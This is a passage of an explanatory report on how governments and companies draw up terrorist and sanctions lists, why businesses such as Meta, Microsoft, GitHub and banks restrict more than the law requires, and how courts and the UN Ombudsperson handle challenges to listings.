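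For the second question, the only good comparison is the department's own earlier treatment of Anthropic. The department had used Claude for military work under Anthropic's restrictions, and found a security risk only after the company refused to drop them. Hegseth also announced the result four days before he signed the finding meant to justify it. Together with Lin's ruling, this is strong evidence of retaliation, but the legal question isn't settled. The Washington court upheld one of the two designations, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November. The dispute also began more than three months before the June export letter, which came from another department.

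### Listings that outlast their reasons

A government can also treat people unfairly by failing to lift an outdated restriction. Nelson Mandela became president of South Africa in 1994, but until 2008 he needed a special waiver to enter the United States because he belonged to the African National Congress (ANC), the party that had led the struggle against apartheid.

The Pentagon included the African National Congress (ANC) in a 1988 guide to terrorist groups, and US immigration law treated its members as a security concern because of its past violence. The ANC was never on the Foreign Terrorist Organization list, which dates from 1997. In April 2008 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told senators she found it embarrassing to have to waive the rules for Nelson Mandela. Congress passed a law to lift the restrictions, and President George W. Bush signed it on 1 July, less than three weeks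 before Mandela's ninetieth birthday.

The United States originally had some basis for restricting ANC members, because the ANC's armed wing planted bombs, including one in Pretoria in 1983 that killed 19 people. Politics probably mattered too, since Washington had treated South Africa's white government as an ally against communism. But neither reason explains why the restriction lasted for 14 years after the ANC won a democratic election. There is no sign that American officials still wanted to punish Mandela. The rule stayed in place until someone changed it, and even his fame did not make that happen quickly. The Secretary of State arranged waivers for Mandela, but less famous ANC members faced the same restriction without that help.

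The Iranian opposition group Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK) pushed much harder to be removed from the State Department's Foreign Terrorist Organization list, which had included it since the list began in 1997. MEK members had killed Americans in Iran in the 1970s, and the group later fought for Saddam Hussein against Iran. It said it had renounced violence in 2001, and American forces disarmed its fighters in Iraq in 2003.

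The MEK's supporters then ran a long campaign in Washington to get it off the list. Former officials from both parties spoke in favor of removal, including former attorney general Michael Mukasey, former FBI director Louis Freeh and former Democratic Party chairman Howard Dean. Several speakers accepted fees. The group also won court rulings on how the State Department had handled its case. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton removed it in September 2012.

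The State Department cited the MEK's renunciation of violence, the lack of confirmed attacks for more than a decade and its cooperation in closing its base in Iraq. Those reasons match the legal test for removal. A court deadline was also about to expire, which explains the timing better than the lobbying does. So the evidence does not show that the MEK bought its removal from the list.

The MEK's case shows unequal access to the listing process. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that advocacy coordinated with a listed group can count as material support, which is a crime. The Treasury investigated payments to some of the speakers at pro-MEK events, but prosecutors charged none of the prominent ones. An immigrant who organised similar events for another listed group would have had good reason to expect worse treatment. The Tamil Tigers were still on the list 16 years after their defeat. By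 then they had no army to restrict, and hardly anyone in Washington had a reason to campaign for their removal.

### What predicts a terrorist designation

Individual cases can't show whether politics affects lists in general, because people tend to pick the most striking ones. Researchers have therefore compared listed groups with violent groups that governments left off. The American list covers only a small fraction of the thousands of groups named in databases of terrorist attacks.

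Beck and Miner (2013), in *Who Gets Designated a Terrorist and Why?*, combined the American, British and EU lists with data on militant groups' attacks, targets and ideologies. They used regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes a group's chance of being listed when the others stay the same. A common model for such yes-or-no outcomes is

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*₁ × attacks + *b*₂ × ideology + *b*₃ × targets

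If *p* is the probability that a government lists a group, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). In an invented example, a secular group has a 20 percent chance of being listed, or odds of 0.25. If an Islamist ideology triples the odds to 0.75, an otherwise identical Islamist group has a 43 percent chance.

Beck and Miner found that groups with an Islamic ideology and groups that attacked aviation were more likely to be listed, while the amount of violence a group had committed did not predict listing well by itself. They attributed this to how officials categorise groups. A group that fits the familiar picture of a terrorist, such as a hijacker, is easier to recognise as terrorist than a group that has killed as many people in a less familiar way.

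The result is evidence that governments do not simply list the most violent groups, but it is weaker evidence of prejudice. Most of the gravest threats to Western countries in this period came from al-Qaida and its allies, and a database of attacks leaves out plots that the police stopped. If Islamist groups had more of these plots against the United States or Europe, the regression would attribute some of the effect of a real threat to ideology. This is hard to correct because the officials who made the lists had secret evidence that researchers could not include in the model.

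It is also hard to tell whether a government lists a group to serve its foreign-policy interests or because the listing will be effective. *Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation, International Cooperation, and Terrorism* (Phillips, 2019) found that after the United States listed groups, attacks declined over time mainly among those operating in countries allied with Washington, whose governments were more likely to help enforce the sanctions. If the State Department listed its allies' enemies first, it might therefore be doing those allies a favour, or it might be choosing the places where a listing works.

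A better test is to compare how several governments treat the same group, because the group's conduct is then the same for all of them. Tominaga, Lee and Lyu have since built a dataset of designations by different governments that makes such comparisons easier. Governments have treated Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and armed movement, differently. The United States listed the whole organisation in 1997, while the EU listed only its military wing, in 2013. Britain extended its ban from the military wing to the whole organisation in 2019.

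Differences in Hezbollah's violence can't explain why Washington and Brussels disagreed about how much of the group to list, because both were judging the same group at the same time. European governments had a foreign-policy interest in continuing to talk to a party that held seats in Lebanon's cabinet. Britain said it changed its listing because it could no longer distinguish the military wing from the political one, although Hezbollah's own leaders had long denied any such division.

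## Why companies restrict more than the law requires

A company risks a fine if it serves someone on the SDN List, but usually loses only a sale if it turns away an innocent customer. This difference explains much of over-compliance, the practice of restricting more people or services than the law requires.

### When refusal pays

Suppose an AI provider can't tell whether a customer is barred, and the chance that he is barred is *p*. A lawful customer earns the provider *v*, and an illegal sale costs it *L*. Serving him is worth (1 − *p*)*v* − *pL* on average, and refusing him is worth nothing, so the provider gains by refusing once

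*p* > *v* / (*v* + *L*)

A $20-a-month subscription brings in $240 a year. For *L*, a cautious lawyer might use the maximum civil penalty under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation* reports that this maximum rose to $377,700 in January 2025. It still applies because the White House budget director told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts after a government shutdown left officials without the price data they needed for the 2026 increase (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

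With those figures, a provider does better by refusing a customer once the chance that the customer is on the SDN List exceeds about 1 in 1,575. If 1,000 customers share a name and one of them is on the list, a provider that can't tell them apart does better by refusing all 1,000. For free users, *v* is close to zero, so almost any risk justifies refusal.

Companies have much less financial reason to refuse large customers. CustomsMobile's *Penalties for violations* gives the maximum as the fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a $1 million contract counts as one transaction, the maximum is $2 million, and refusal makes financial sense only when the risk of a violation is above 1 in 3. No sensible company would knowingly run a risk that high, because a wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. But a company can afford to investigate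 a million-dollar customer. An hour of a lawyer's time may cost more than a student's subscription brings in all year, so closing the student's account is cheaper than investigating it.

The Treasury rarely imposes the maximum penalty, however. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3 million for 1,339 apparent violations, involving sales to listed people and to customers in places such as Cuba, Iran and Crimea. The legal maximum was about $405 million. Microsoft had reported the violations itself, which reduced the penalty to about $2,200 per violation. At that rate, a company saves money by refusing a $240 customer only if the chance that the customer is barred is above about 1 in 10.

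In October 2026 the freight company Pegasus paid $175,015 for ten apparent violations, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office of Foreign* (2026). Pegasus had helped import a machine from a listed supplier and had taken six months to fully answer a subpoena. The payment comes to about $17,500 per violation and a threshold of roughly 1 in 74.

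If fines were the only cost, a company that refuses customers at odds of 1 in 1,575 would probably be far too cautious, especially since the Treasury never discovers some violations. But a company under investigation also pays lawyers, searches years of records and may worry its bank.

### Why mistakes lean towards refusal

The Treasury can fine a company that didn't know its customer was on the SDN List. In 2019 Apple agreed to pay about $467,000 after its App Store hosted apps from a listed Slovenian software company. Apple's screening software had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The next year Amazon settled a case in which its software had missed addresses that spelled Crimea with a K.

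After cases like these, a company has good reason to accept looser matches, even though they stop more innocent people. The employees who review the matches have a similar incentive. They may have to explain to investigators why they approved a listed customer, but nobody is likely to ask them about a student they wrongly refused.

Customers who are wrongly refused have little legal recourse. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) protects companies from lawsuits over actions taken in good faith to comply with it. Discrimination law may help a customer refused because of her national origin, but she would have to prove that this was the reason, and the company may have told her only that she broke its terms.

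A penalty for wrongful refusal would change the calculation considerably. If refusing an innocent customer cost the company *w*, refusal would pay only when

*p* > (*v* + *w*) / (*v* + *w* + *L*)

If *w* is $10,000 and *L* is the maximum fine, the threshold rises from 1 in 1,575 to about 1 in 38. The company would then have a reason to spend an hour checking who the student is.

### Charities and migrants

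Banks have the longest record of over-compliance. When they drop whole groups of customers, they call it de-risking. Eckert, Guinane and Hall (2017), in *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*, surveyed American charities that work abroad and found that two-thirds had trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers and higher fees were the most common problems. About 6 percent had lost an account.

Migrants have lost services too. In 2013 Barclays told many money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest firm sending money to Somalia, where many families live on money from relatives abroad. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order in London that kept its account open, and the two companies later settled. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most of the money Somalis in the United States sent home, closed the accounts of the firms sending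 it.

The banks had reasons to worry. The militant group al-Shabaab controlled parts of Somalia, and banks struggled to verify who received money there. In 2012 HSBC had agreed to pay $1.9 billion over money laundering and sanctions violations, and in 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. BNP had deliberately hidden those clients' identities, so its case is a poor guide to how authorities would treat an honest mistake. But a bank earning small fees from Somali transfers had little reason to risk a penalty. Some transfer firms turned to couriers carrying cash, which is harder for police to trace.

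### Programmers in Iran

In July 2019 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran, Crimea and Syria. Users there could still reach public code but lost private projects and paid services. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company was doing no more than the law required.

GitHub then asked the Treasury for permission to serve Iran. In January 2021 it obtained a licence to offer free and paid services to individuals and organisations there, according to The Next Web's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021). Slashdot's *GitHub Secures License To Operate In Iran* (2021) reports that it was still seeking similar licences for Crimea and Syria.

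Company restrictions had also worked against the American goal of uncensored internet access for Iranians. They did particular harm to activists and dissidents, who depend on secure software, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021). If Friedman was right about the law, GitHub's original block was ordinary compliance. The licence shows that a company can sometimes get the law relaxed, but few have as much reason to try as GitHub did. An application costs about the same whether a company has a hundred users in Iran or a hundred thousand, and many of those users pay nothing.

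In December 2018 the messaging company Slack went too far and closed the accounts of people who had only visited Iran, including a doctoral student in Vancouver who said he had no teammates in Iran. Slack had used internet addresses to identify people in embargoed countries, and it mistook some travellers for residents. It apologised and restored accounts.

### The court in The Hague

Officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), whom the United States sanctioned over the court's investigations of Israelis and Americans, have lost many everyday services. Judge Kimberly Prost learned that Amazon had cancelled her account when its voice assistant, Alexa, stopped answering, according to The Irish Times' *‘It’s surreal’* (2025). She lost her credit cards, and a wedding gift she had sent by bank transfer went missing for weeks. Expedia cancelled her colleague Nicolas Guillou's hotel booking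 in France, as heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA* reports.

As American companies, Amazon and Expedia generally had to stop dealing with the judges, but European banks did not have the same duty. Verfassungsblog (2025) gives the example of a bank in the EU that closes a sanctioned person's account because it fears for its American business. The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026) reports that a Dutch bank cancelled one judge's card. Even a bank willing to serve the judge would find it hard to replace the card, because most European cards use the American networks Visa or Mastercard.

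The law is less clear about free services. IEEPA exempts personal communications that involve no transfer of anything of value, so an American company could perhaps let a sanctioned judge keep a free email account. But the company would risk a fine to keep a user who brings in almost no revenue.

Prost and two other judges sued the US government in June 2026. They called the listing a "financial death penalty" and said it had in some cases caused them to lose health insurance, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court judges sue US to overturn sanctions listing* (2026).

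The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled the email account of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection".

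In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that cutting off Khan was the court's decision, "not Microsoft's", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The MP Martin Wrigley objected that Khan had no reason to give up the account himself. Milward replied that the court can switch its users' accounts on and off, as Parliament can. Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in this evidence and asked for a correction, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

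The apology weakens Milward's version of events, but it doesn't establish who disconnected Khan. Microsoft's other statements are compatible with either version, because the company could have cut off one official while serving everyone else at the court. If the court disconnected him, it may have given up his account to protect the rest.

The United States put the court itself on the SDN List on 9 October 2026, after sanctioning 17 individuals and organisations under the same order, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). The Treasury issued a licence the same day for certain telecommunications and business software, so American suppliers can probably continue some services to the court. They now need that licence to do so, even if they have promised the court that service will continue.

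Microsoft acted more selectively when it enforced its own rules against a large customer. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud and AI services for Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence that supported parts of a Guardian report about mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft (2025) said it had discussed the decision with the ministry and would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel. Sanctions law would not have let it choose which services to disable, but the ministry was also a large enough customer to justify a careful review.

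Few documented closures of AI accounts clearly result from over-compliance with sanctions. The judges who lost their Google accounts would also have lost any access those accounts gave them to Google's AI models. Russian citizens abroad said Anthropic closed their Claude accounts after passport checks. Those closures may be another example, but Anthropic hasn't explained them and may have been enforcing its own rules. The clearest case of over-compliance involves export controls. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down two models worldwide under an order that restricted only foreigners.

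### Meta's secret list

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, keeps a list of "dangerous organizations and individuals". It bars them from its services and limits what other users may post about them.

The second restriction goes further than American law. Coordinating advocacy with a designated terrorist group can be a crime, but praising the group independently is not, and no American law requires Facebook to remove such praise.

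Meta, then called Facebook, kept the names secret until October 2021, when the news site The Intercept published a copy of the list with more than 4,000 entries. They included charities, hospitals, hundreds of music acts and people who had died long ago. The company sorted the entries into three tiers.

| Tier in 2021 | Who was in it | What other users could post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terrorist, hate and criminal groups, and people linked to them | No praise or support |
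| 2 | Armed groups that mainly fight governments, many of them Syrian rebels | Praise for non-violent acts only |
| 3 | Mostly American right-wing militias and conspiracy movements | Most praise |

More than half the entries on Meta's list were in the terrorism category. For nearly 1,000 of these, Meta cited the US Treasury's list of global terrorists as the source. Meta's published rules also place groups that the US government designates as terrorist organisations in the strictest tier. Meta therefore copied many of its names from the US government and chose the rest itself.

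Critics objected that most names in the terrorism category came from the Middle East and South Asia, while mostly white American militias got the most lenient treatment. The comparison is troubling, but it omits that Meta had also put more than 250 white supremacist groups in the strictest tier and that many of the militias had never carried out an attack. Outsiders would need to compare groups with similar records of violence to tell whether Meta treated them differently.

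Meta said it kept the list secret to limit legal risk, protect security and stop groups from evading its rules. These are weak reasons to hide names copied from the Treasury, which publishes them, but better reasons to hide the name of a small militia that might change it if it knew Meta was watching. Because the list was secret, users could break a rule about someone they didn't know was on it.

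### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta created and funds, can order Meta to restore a post, but its broader recommendations aren't binding. Several of its early cases involved people who had discussed a listed person or group without supporting violence.

| Decision | What the user posted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | A quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels, meant as criticism of Donald Trump | The Board overturned the removal |
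| July 2021 | A call to discuss the prison isolation of Abdullah Öcalan, founder of the Kurdish armed group PKK | Meta restored the post once the Board took the case |
| September 2021 | An Al Jazeera news report about Hamas's armed wing, shared by a user in Egypt | Meta restored the post once the Board took the case |
| September 2022 | An Indian newspaper's report that the Taliban planned to reopen schools for girls | Meta restored the post once the Board took the case |

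The Öcalan case revealed a mistake that had probably affected many other people. In 2017, Meta wrote guidance that allowed users to discuss Öcalan's prison conditions, but it lost that guidance in 2018 when it moved to a new review system. Nobody at Meta noticed for three years, until the Board selected the case.

These cases can't show how often Meta makes mistakes, because the Board picks only a handful from a huge number of appeals. In January 2025, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that 10 to 20 percent of the company's recent removals, across all its rules, may have been errors. Meta announced that it would rely less on automated removal for minor violations but keep using it for serious ones, including terrorism.

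The Egyptian case led to a review by the consultancy BSR, which reported in 2022 that Meta had removed too much Arabic content during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. BSR thought the bias was unintentional. It pointed out that governments' terrorist lists focus disproportionately on Muslim people and groups, so a company that relies on those lists will restrict Arabic speakers more often even if its moderators apply the rules evenly.

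People often translate the Arabic word *shaheed* as "martyr", but speakers also use it for accident victims and civilians killed in war. Meta treated it as praise whenever a user applied it to someone on its list of dangerous organizations and individuals. In March 2024 Meta's Oversight Board found that the company removed more posts over this word than over any other single word or phrase, and called the blanket ban disproportionate. The Board recommended removing such posts only when they also contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, or broke another rule.

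Meta accepted this in July 2024. It had already published its definitions of the tiers in 2021, and in 2023 it allowed more news reporting and more discussion of elections, peace talks and human rights. The Board had also urged Meta, in its first case on the subject, to publish the list itself. Meta declined, so users who now have more freedom to discuss listed people still cannot check who those people are.

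### American choices and foreign users

In 2021, someone in Beirut could legally praise a Hezbollah candidate's plan to repair the roads. But Meta followed the American list, which covers all of Hezbollah, not just its military wing, so Facebook's rules forbade the praise.

The Beirut resident can't vote for the American president whose officials keep the list. She also has little chance in an American court. Only the designated group can challenge the designation directly, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution. Suing Meta would be hard too, because American law gives platforms broad protection when they remove posts. EU law lets users take such disputes to an outside body, but Lebanon is not in the EU.

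Meta's rules can also affect people who dislike the listed group. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, WhatsApp shut down a hotline the Taliban had set up for residents to report violence and looting. Meta didn't want to help a group under US sanctions, but residents lost a way to seek help from the only authorities left in the city.

Meta can reasonably defend using a government's list. Armed groups recruit and raise money online, and a company that judged every group itself would have even more power. The American list is public and has legal criteria. If Meta followed each country's list instead, it would have to enforce Russia's bans on a nonexistent "international LGBT movement" and on Alexei Navalny's organisation.

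Legal risk justifies banning listed groups better than it justifies limiting what other users write about them. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the family of a man killed by Islamic State could not hold Twitter and other platforms liable merely because the group had used their services. The ruling makes a lawsuit over an ordinary user's praise much less likely to succeed, though it did not make it lawful to give a listed group an account. Meta could therefore keep Hezbollah off Facebook and still let people in Beirut discuss its candidates freely.

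## Notice, reasons and independent review

Facebook users in Beirut have no way to contest the American list behind Meta's rules, but people and companies named on a list sometimes can. Since 2001, courts in Europe and the United States have ordered governments to warn listed parties, explain the accusation or produce evidence for it. Some of these rulings led to a removal within months, but after others the name stayed on the list for years.

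### Yassin Kadi and the European courts

In October 2001 a UN committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its al-Qaida list. The United States accused him of funding the group through a charity, which he denied. The EU copied the UN list into its own law and froze his assets, and nobody showed him the evidence.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2008 that the freeze on Kadi's assets was unlawful. It held that the EU must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a UN decision, and that the EU had denied Kadi a hearing and any real review by a judge. But the judges kept the freeze in place for three months so that officials could correct the procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi the UN committee's short summary of reasons, considered his reply and froze his assets again.

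The first judgment gave Kadi an accusation he could answer, but it did not release his money. He sued again, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that the authorities had to be able to prove at least one of their reasons to a judge. In Kadi's case they had proved none. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after 11 years.

An American judge upheld Kadi's separate place on the SDN List in March 2012, seven months before the UN removed him from its own list. American judges reviewing such a listing ask only whether the Treasury's file contains a reasonable basis for it, which is a much easier test for the government. The Treasury removed him from the SDN List in 2014.

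### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the office of Ombudsperson in December 2009, 15 months after Kadi's first victory. The Charity & Security Network describes the office as a response to complaints about the lack of due process. The Kadi judgment also gave the Council a practical reason to act, because European governments could not reliably enforce a UN list that European judges kept striking down.

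A person or group that wants to be removed from the Security Council's list for Islamic State and al-Qaida petitions the Ombudsperson. She spends four months asking governments for information, then two months discussing the case with the petitioner, usually including an interview. She can extend each stage by two months. She then reports to the Security Council committee on whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Including the time the committee has to decide, a successful petition takes about nine months, or more than a year with both extensions.

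At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments, and removal still required all 15 committee members to agree. If each member had a 95 percent chance of agreeing and decided independently, all 15 would agree only 46 percent of the time (0.95¹⁵). In 2011 the Council reversed the rule. All 15 must now agree to keep a name the Ombudsperson recommends removing, so a single government can no longer block a removal in the committee by staying silent or refusing to give a reason. Any member can still refer a case to the full Council, but none is known to have done so.

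By 26 September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions and completed 102 cases, of which 71 ended in removal and 31 in refusal (United Nations, 2024). That is a success rate of 70 percent, down from 77 percent in 2018, when 57 of 74 completed cases had ended in removal (United Nations, 2018). Only 14 of the 28 cases completed between the two reports ended in removal. The clearest mistakes, many of them from the hurried listings after September 2001, may have been removed first.

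People with a good case are more likely to petition, so these figures don't show that 70 percent of all the names on the list are wrong. The Ombudsperson also considers whether a listing is justified now, so a man who did help al-Qaida in 2001 can succeed by showing that he has since broken with it. Still, governments had persuaded the committee to list all these petitioners, and an independent reviewer who checked their cases recommended removing most of them.

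The Ombudsperson's office reaches few people. It received no new petitions in the months before its September 2024 report. People on the UN's other sanctions lists must instead apply through an official called the Focal Point, according to the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting*. The first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, is now an International Criminal Court judge and is on the American SDN List, which has no Ombudsperson.

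### The right to a warning in American law

The leading American rulings on notice concern the MEK, the Iranian opposition group, and its affiliate, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). Judge Garcia (2026) summarises them in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Secretary of State should have told the two organisations that she planned to designate them, shown them the unclassified evidence and let them reply, at least in writing. She could postpone these steps only if she showed a specific need to do so.

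The judges nevertheless left both organisations on the list while the State Department corrected its procedure. The department considered the organisations' replies and kept them listed, and the court upheld its decisions in 2003 and 2004.

The MEK won again in 2010. The State Department had accepted evidence from the group when it asked to come off the list, but showed it the unclassified file only after refusing the request. The court again left the listing in place and sent the case back. Almost two years later the department still hadn't decided, so the judges gave Secretary of State Hillary Clinton four months and warned that they would otherwise cancel the designation themselves. Two rulings on notice had not produced a decision, but under this threat she removed the group days before the deadline.

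Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, sued after the Treasury froze its assets in 2004 and put it on the SDN List. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that the Treasury had told the charity only one of its three reasons for the listing. The Treasury could have sent an unclassified summary of the classified evidence or shown the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. But the judges concluded that neither step would have changed the outcome and upheld the listing.

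Travellers had more success against the no-fly list, which the US government uses to keep suspected terrorists off planes. The government used to answer complaints with a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that the person was on the list. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this process violated the Constitution, in a case brought by Ayman Latif and 12 other Americans who had been unable to board flights. That October the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list, but didn't say when it had removed them.

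The US government changed the procedure for challenging a place on its No Fly List in 2015. American citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding can now learn whether they are on the list, ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons and send a reply. An appeals court upheld the new procedure in 2019, even though the government may withhold some or all of its reasons.

Agencies can also avoid a ruling by removing the person who sued from the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said FBI agents had offered to take him off the no-fly list if he became an informant. The government removed him in 2016, while his lawsuit was under way, and argued that this ended the case. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for the same reasons. If his account is true, agents used the list to try to recruit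 him, and ending the case would have kept that conduct out of court.

### The Pentagon misreads its sources

Chinese companies have had better results when they challenged the Pentagon's evidence. In January 2021, the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of the 1260H List, partly because its founder had received a Chinese government award. A federal judge found the evidence too weak and suspended the listing in March. The Pentagon agreed to remove the company in May.

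WuXi AppTec, a drug-services company, used the same approach in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected all three of the Pentagon's grounds for listing the company in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

One ground was the Pentagon's mistake about a Chinese state fund's investment. The fund had put 5.32 percent of its money into WuXi shares, but the Pentagon thought it owned 5.32 percent of WuXi. WuXi calculated that the fund's holding was worth about $200,000, or 0.001 percent of the company. A 5.32 percent stake would have been worth $850 million, more than 40 times everything the fund owned.

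The other two grounds relied on a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. The Pentagon treated the table as proof that WuXi had won approval for research with universities under a Chinese defence agency and with a military hospital. But the applicants in the table were other organisations, many of them Western drug companies. WuXi or its subsidiaries were listed only as an outside laboratory. Chief Judge James Boasberg observed that the Pentagon's logic would also make the University of Michigan, which the table listed as the applicant for one study, a Chinese military company.

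WuXi had been talking to the Pentagon for almost two years by then. It briefed officials in August 2024 and stayed off the next list. It met them again in November 2025, unaware that the Deputy Secretary of Defense had already told Congress that the company belonged on the list. The published justification was one sentence, and WuXi saw the report behind it only after suing. It could then explain the mistakes within weeks. A chance to speak does little to help a company that doesn't know which facts are in dispute.

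Boasberg suspended the listing on 7 August, less than two months after WuXi sued. The speed mattered because several American firms had already paused or cancelled work with WuXi, and a supplier had stopped shipments. A drug developer that switches laboratories may have to repeat tests and file new papers with regulators, so it is unlikely to switch back. WuXi could not recover these losses later because the US government is generally immune from claims for damages.

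On 9 November a government notice showed that the Pentagon had removed WuXi from its military company list (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction*, 2026). The notice described the removal as "without prejudice to relisting" (Zhang, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, 2026). The Pentagon may try again with better evidence, as Boasberg had expressly allowed.

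CNA's *US judge blocks Pentagon from listing WuXi as Chinese military-linked firm* (2026) reports that WuXi had called its listing "the product of political pressure". Judge Boasberg didn't need to decide whether that was true. Judges can check a percentage against a source much more easily than they can find out why an official wanted a name on a list, so a company that believes its listing was political usually does better by looking for factual errors.

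### What Hesai and DJI won

The appeals court in Washington decided two more 1260H cases in the same month. Neither company came off the list.

Hesai makes laser sensors that help cars detect what is around them. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024. In October it cancelled that listing and issued a new one the same day on additional grounds, without first giving Hesai a chance to respond. On 18 August 2026 the judges ruled that this violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Before it makes a listing final, the Pentagon must notify the company, show it the unclassified material it intends to rely on and give it a meaningful opportunity to respond. As in the MEK cases, the judges left the listing in place.

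The government argued that the error was harmless because Hesai hadn't said what evidence it would have submitted. A similar argument had defeated Al Haramain. Judge Garcia rejected the government's argument because nobody could know how Hesai would have answered evidence it had never seen.

The drone maker DJI had lost its due process claim four days earlier, in another opinion by the same judge. Under American law, a company challenging an official label must show that the label damages its reputation, and also that either the label takes away a legal right, such as eligibility for government contracts, or the stigma nearly stops it from doing business. Hesai argued that it had lost a legal right, but DJI argued only that the stigma hurt its business. That argument could not succeed for a company that, according to testimony the court cited, held 90 percent of the world's consumer drone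 market. DJI lost because of the argument its lawyers chose, and it should be able to use Hesai's argument against a later listing.

DJI won on a different point. The Pentagon had written a section explaining how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, then blacked out everything but the heading. The trial judge upheld the finding without reading the hidden text, relying on other parts of the file and the arguments of the government's lawyers. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the appeals court ruled that a judge may uphold a listing only for the official's own reasons. The trial judge can now read the classified explanation and decide whether DJI's lawyers may see any of it. DJI stays on the list in the meantime.

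The court also refused to make the Pentagon explain why it had listed DJI but not Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan. China had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings subsidies, and DJI said the other three companies also had it. The judges said an agency must explain different treatment only when it has considered the other companies. Otherwise it would have to investigate every similar company in the world before listing one. That limit is sensible, but it makes selective listing very hard to prove in court, because an official who wants to spare a company can avoid considering it.

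The government can also issue a new yearly list before a court rules on an old one. DJI was challenging its January 2025 listing and Hesai its October 2024 listing, and by the time they won, the Pentagon had listed both again in June 2026. DJI's new entry gives additional reasons, including a Chinese industrial award, so even a complete victory over the old listing might not remove the company from the list.

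### Britain's appeals commission

The British tribunal that hears appeals from banned groups is the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission, and it can see secret evidence.

The British government banned the MEK, an Iranian opposition group, in 2001. In 2006, 35 MPs and peers asked the Home Secretary to lift the ban. He refused, and they appealed to the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission. In November 2007 the commission found that no reasonable minister could still have believed the MEK was concerned in terrorism, and ordered the government to put the group's removal from the banned list before Parliament. The Court of Appeal refused the government permission to appeal in May 2008, and Parliament lifted the ban in June.

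The EU took the MEK off its terrorist list in January 2009, after EU courts had ruled against the listing three times. The United States did so in September 2012, more than four years after Britain. The MEK was the same group in all three places, so its conduct can't explain the delay. American law also asks whether a group threatens American interests, which accounts for part of the delay. But the British tribunal decided for itself whether the evidence supported the minister's decision and could order the minister to act, while the American judges returned the decision to the State Department and waited for it to act.

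The commission doesn't always get a group removed. In 2020 it found that the Home Secretary had made errors in refusing to lift the ban on the Tamil Tigers. It sent the decision back, the Home Secretary refused again, and the commission upheld the new refusal in 2024.

The route is also slow for a newly banned group, which must first ask the minister to reverse the ban and wait for a refusal. Judges therefore let Palestine Action's co-founder go straight to the High Court.

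### Handling evidence the listed party can't see

Governments have good reasons to hide some evidence, but a listed party can't answer what it can't see. Courts have tried several compromises.

The simplest way to give reasons without naming a source is to provide a summary. An official might tell a company that it "supplied guidance chips to a missile factory in 2023" without revealing who reported it, and the company can then check its sales records. The risk of exposing the source is small when many people could have known the fact, but greater when only three did. Officials can respond to that risk by making the summary so vague that it is useless, like the Pentagon's one-line reason for listing Tencent.

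In Britain, courts can appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who reads the secret evidence and argues for the listed party. Once she has read it, she normally can't discuss the case with that party without permission. If the evidence includes a report that a man attended a meeting in Karachi in March 2019, she can challenge the quality of the report, but she can't ask him where he was that month. He may have a hospital record showing he was elsewhere and not know that it's relevant.

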